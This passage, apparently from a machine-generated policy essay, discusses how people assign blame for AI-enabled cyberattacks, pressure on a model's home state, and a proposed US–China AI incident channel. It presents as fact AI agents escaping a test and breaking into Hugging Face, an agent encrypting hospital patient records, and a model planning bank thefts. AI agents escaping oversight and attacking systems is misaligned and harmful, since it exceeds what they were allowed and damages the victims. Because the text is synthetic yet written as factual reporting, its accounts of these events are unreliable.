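In the fifth experiment, the researchers split the AI into a language model, which planned the theft, and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants blamed the tool (79) more than the model (70), and both far more than the user (28). If people think about real attacks the same way, they might blame ARTEX, which ran the commands against South Korean banks, more than DeepSeek's model. Because both are Chinese, headlines about "Chinese AI" would hide that difference.

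Nguyen and colleagues found in a study of mock jurors that blame can also shift when people are no longer allowed to assign it to the AI. Each juror judged two of four accidents, which involved a faked kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

In the manuscript case, one juror first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company that had deployed the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the same juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell even though there was one fewer party to blame. Part of such a shift toward the victim and the user can be arithmetic, because every share tends to grow when one party drops out. Allowing for this lowers the researchers' estimate of how often blame moved to the victim or the user from 73% to 27%.

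So when people can't blame one culprit, they do not always blame the next most responsible party. This only loosely supports the worry about an operator whom nobody can find, because these jurors were removing an AI from a list rather than a missing criminal.

Earlier survey experiments measured support for retaliation after cyberattacks. *Warring from the virtual to the real* (Kreps and Das, 2017) found that Americans were much more willing to support airstrikes after a cyberattack that killed Americans than after one that did economic damage. Agreement between the political parties about who was responsible had a smaller effect, but it raised support for a wider range of responses. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) varied an attack's method and scale, and how quickly and certainly officials identified the attacker. Scale made little difference to support for retaliation,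 while the speed and certainty of the identification mattered most. If that is right, using a model's origin as evidence is dangerous because it can make an uncertain case look settled.

None of these experiments varied the model's country of origin. A suitable experiment would describe the same attack to everyone, but randomly vary whether the model was Chinese, American or French and whether the police had identified the operator. If participants blamed China for a Chinese model only when the operator was unknown, they would be using the country as a substitute for a known culprit. If they also blamed China after reading that the police had arrested a Russian for the attack, identifying the operator would not be enough to stop them from blaming the model's home country.

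### The case for pressing the home state

A government that never pressed home states would give up what may be its only influence over a developer that ignores misuse or, as Lee complains of Chinese companies, does not report it. Beijing, for example, can give DeepSeek orders that Malaysia cannot. A home state can also require tests before a release, which no victim's government can do.

Foreign pressure has sometimes worked, but there is no clear example of it making the release of an open-weight model safer. Israel tightened its rules for spyware customers at the end of 2021, after France had demanded explanations and the United States had penalised NSO. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy after South Korea had downloads of its app suspended. These cases are only limited evidence for open-weight models, because Israel licensed each spyware sale and DeepSeek wanted its Korean users back.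 Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work, apparently by its own choice. A short delay is therefore evidently practical, and a government could demand a longer one.

Pressure on a model's home state could not affect the copies that people already have, but it could stop or delay the release of more capable models. Open-weight models are improving quickly, and if next year's model can break into networks that today's cannot, holding it back would prevent attacks. It would prevent fewer if a developer in another country soon released a similar model, so pressure on one home state works best when other states apply the same rule to their own developers.

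Public blame could also stop developers and governments from sharing what they know. Zhipu warned in August that GLM-5.3 was very good at hacking. Three months later, the House committees used tests of the model as evidence of the risks from Chinese AI. The committees had good reason to discuss those risks, but the next Chinese developer might say less. American companies face the same choice. OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and no government appears to have blamed the United States. If other countries had responded with sanctions on American AI, the next company might have consulted its lawyers before telling the victim.

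Making a request instead of an accusation avoids much of this damage. Malaysia could ask Beijing to have DeepSeek close the Zhuhai operator's account without claiming that China was behind the attacks. If Beijing then did nothing, a public accusation would make more sense than one made on the first day.

A private request can fail too. China could acknowledge Malaysia's message and do nothing, and nobody else would know. Governments that want an answer could set a date after which they will publish the request. This would give China some reason to act before then, and Malaysia would not have to accuse anyone in the meantime.

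### The US–China agreement on AI incidents

The United States and China have begun setting up a way to talk before they accuse each other. Their last official talks on AI had been in May 2024, according to CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. After President Trump visited China in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to resume them (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In Manhattan on 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip exports out of the discussion.

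Each government put the result in writing at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed to establish them |
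| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | The two countries agreed to set one up for "SI incidents" | The two sides agreed to set one up for "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence," so the difference may be only in wording. But neither text defines an incident, and a government that did not want to report a hacked bank could argue that no superintelligence was involved. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

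Bessent described American hopes for the talks in a speech on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. China's public summary did not list testing as a subject. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that neither government had announced who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or what to do after an alert. 王 had written in September that the channel was still a concept and that the two sides disagreed about who would decide what counts as a serious threat. China did not want the United States to set that threshold alone.

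Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America (2026) found no such promise in the written statements released after the talks.

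Even if both countries keep that promise, it may not prevent much. Humans took part in the operation against the Chinese cargo ship from the start, and some of them sent the aircraft. The operation stopped because somebody checked the evidence.

The written agreement on incidents contains only plans to talk and to build a channel. Neither government appears to have reported using the channel, and it is unclear whether anyone could have used it by early December.

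### What an alert would have to contain

Elmgren and Koh want a channel for technical facts only. They would keep it voluntary, put civilian agencies in charge, and have officials use it regularly so that it works in an emergency. The existing military telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and the agent in the hospital case would have encrypted the patient records long before then. They would not use the channel to argue about who carried out an attack, and they would deal with clearly hostile state attacks elsewhere.

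It is sensible to leave accusations out of an alert, but the officials who send it often won't know whether a state was involved, so they need to be able to report an attack by an unknown operator and ask for help. To prevent wrongful blame, their messages would need to cover at least the following.

| Information | Who might have it | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The model's exact version, and how investigators identified it | The victim's investigators, with the developer's help | Blaming the wrong developer |
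| Whether the model ran on the developer's service or from a downloaded copy | The host or the developer | Blaming a developer that could not have seen the attack |
| Server addresses and account names, with a request to save the records | The victim's investigators | Calling a government complicit before it knows anything |
| Any test or accident that could explain the attack | The developer, through its government | Treating an accident as an attack |
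| What nobody yet knows about the operator | Both governments | Treating the model's nationality as the operator's |
| Corrections to earlier messages | Both governments | Leaving a false accusation in place |

Mistakes can be corrected only if someone reviews the incident afterwards. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose such reviews, along with shared definitions, routine exchanges and rules for sending alerts. They model their proposal on a US–China agreement on military encounters at sea, because regular meetings on a narrow subject have kept that agreement going.

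The Hugging Face break-in shows both the value and the limits of a hotline between governments. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Chinese investigators might have seen a skilled attack from American servers and suspected an American spy agency. A message from Washington that the agents had escaped from a test could have calmed them. But OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until a week later, so Washington could not have sent that message before then. A hotline will be slow if companies are slow to report incidents to their own governments, and Elmgren and Koh concede that both countries have weak domestic reporting systems.

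Open-weight models make it harder to establish whether the home country's government was involved. If someone downloaded Llama and used it to attack a Chinese bank, the US government could truthfully say it knew nothing about the attack, and China would have to decide whether to believe it. The hosting provider would have the useful evidence, so China would also need to contact the country where the servers were.

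The Chinese government could also be responsible for the harm. If American investigators sent China the address of a server that Chinese spies were using, the spies could wipe it within minutes. Investigators would have to copy the evidence before alerting China, and leave out of the alert anything that revealed how they had found the server. That would delay the alert, and both sides would probably withhold more information than they needed to.

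Elmgren and Koh also limit their channel to incidents that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. This would keep out routine hacking, but it might also exclude an attack on one hospital. The South Korean breaches might not have qualified in their first days either, and newspapers had already been writing about a Chinese AI tool for a month when the full scale of those breaches became known.

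South Korea could not have used the channel anyway, because it connects only Washington and Beijing. Elmgren and Koh prefer two parties because adding others would bring in more competing interests. But most victims of Lamehug, the Zhuhai operator and the bank hacker were in third countries. The United States could pass on a warning from Seoul, but Beijing might treat a South Korean request for help as an American accusation. Seoul would do better to have its own contact in Beijing who could act the same day on the address of a server in Hong Kong.
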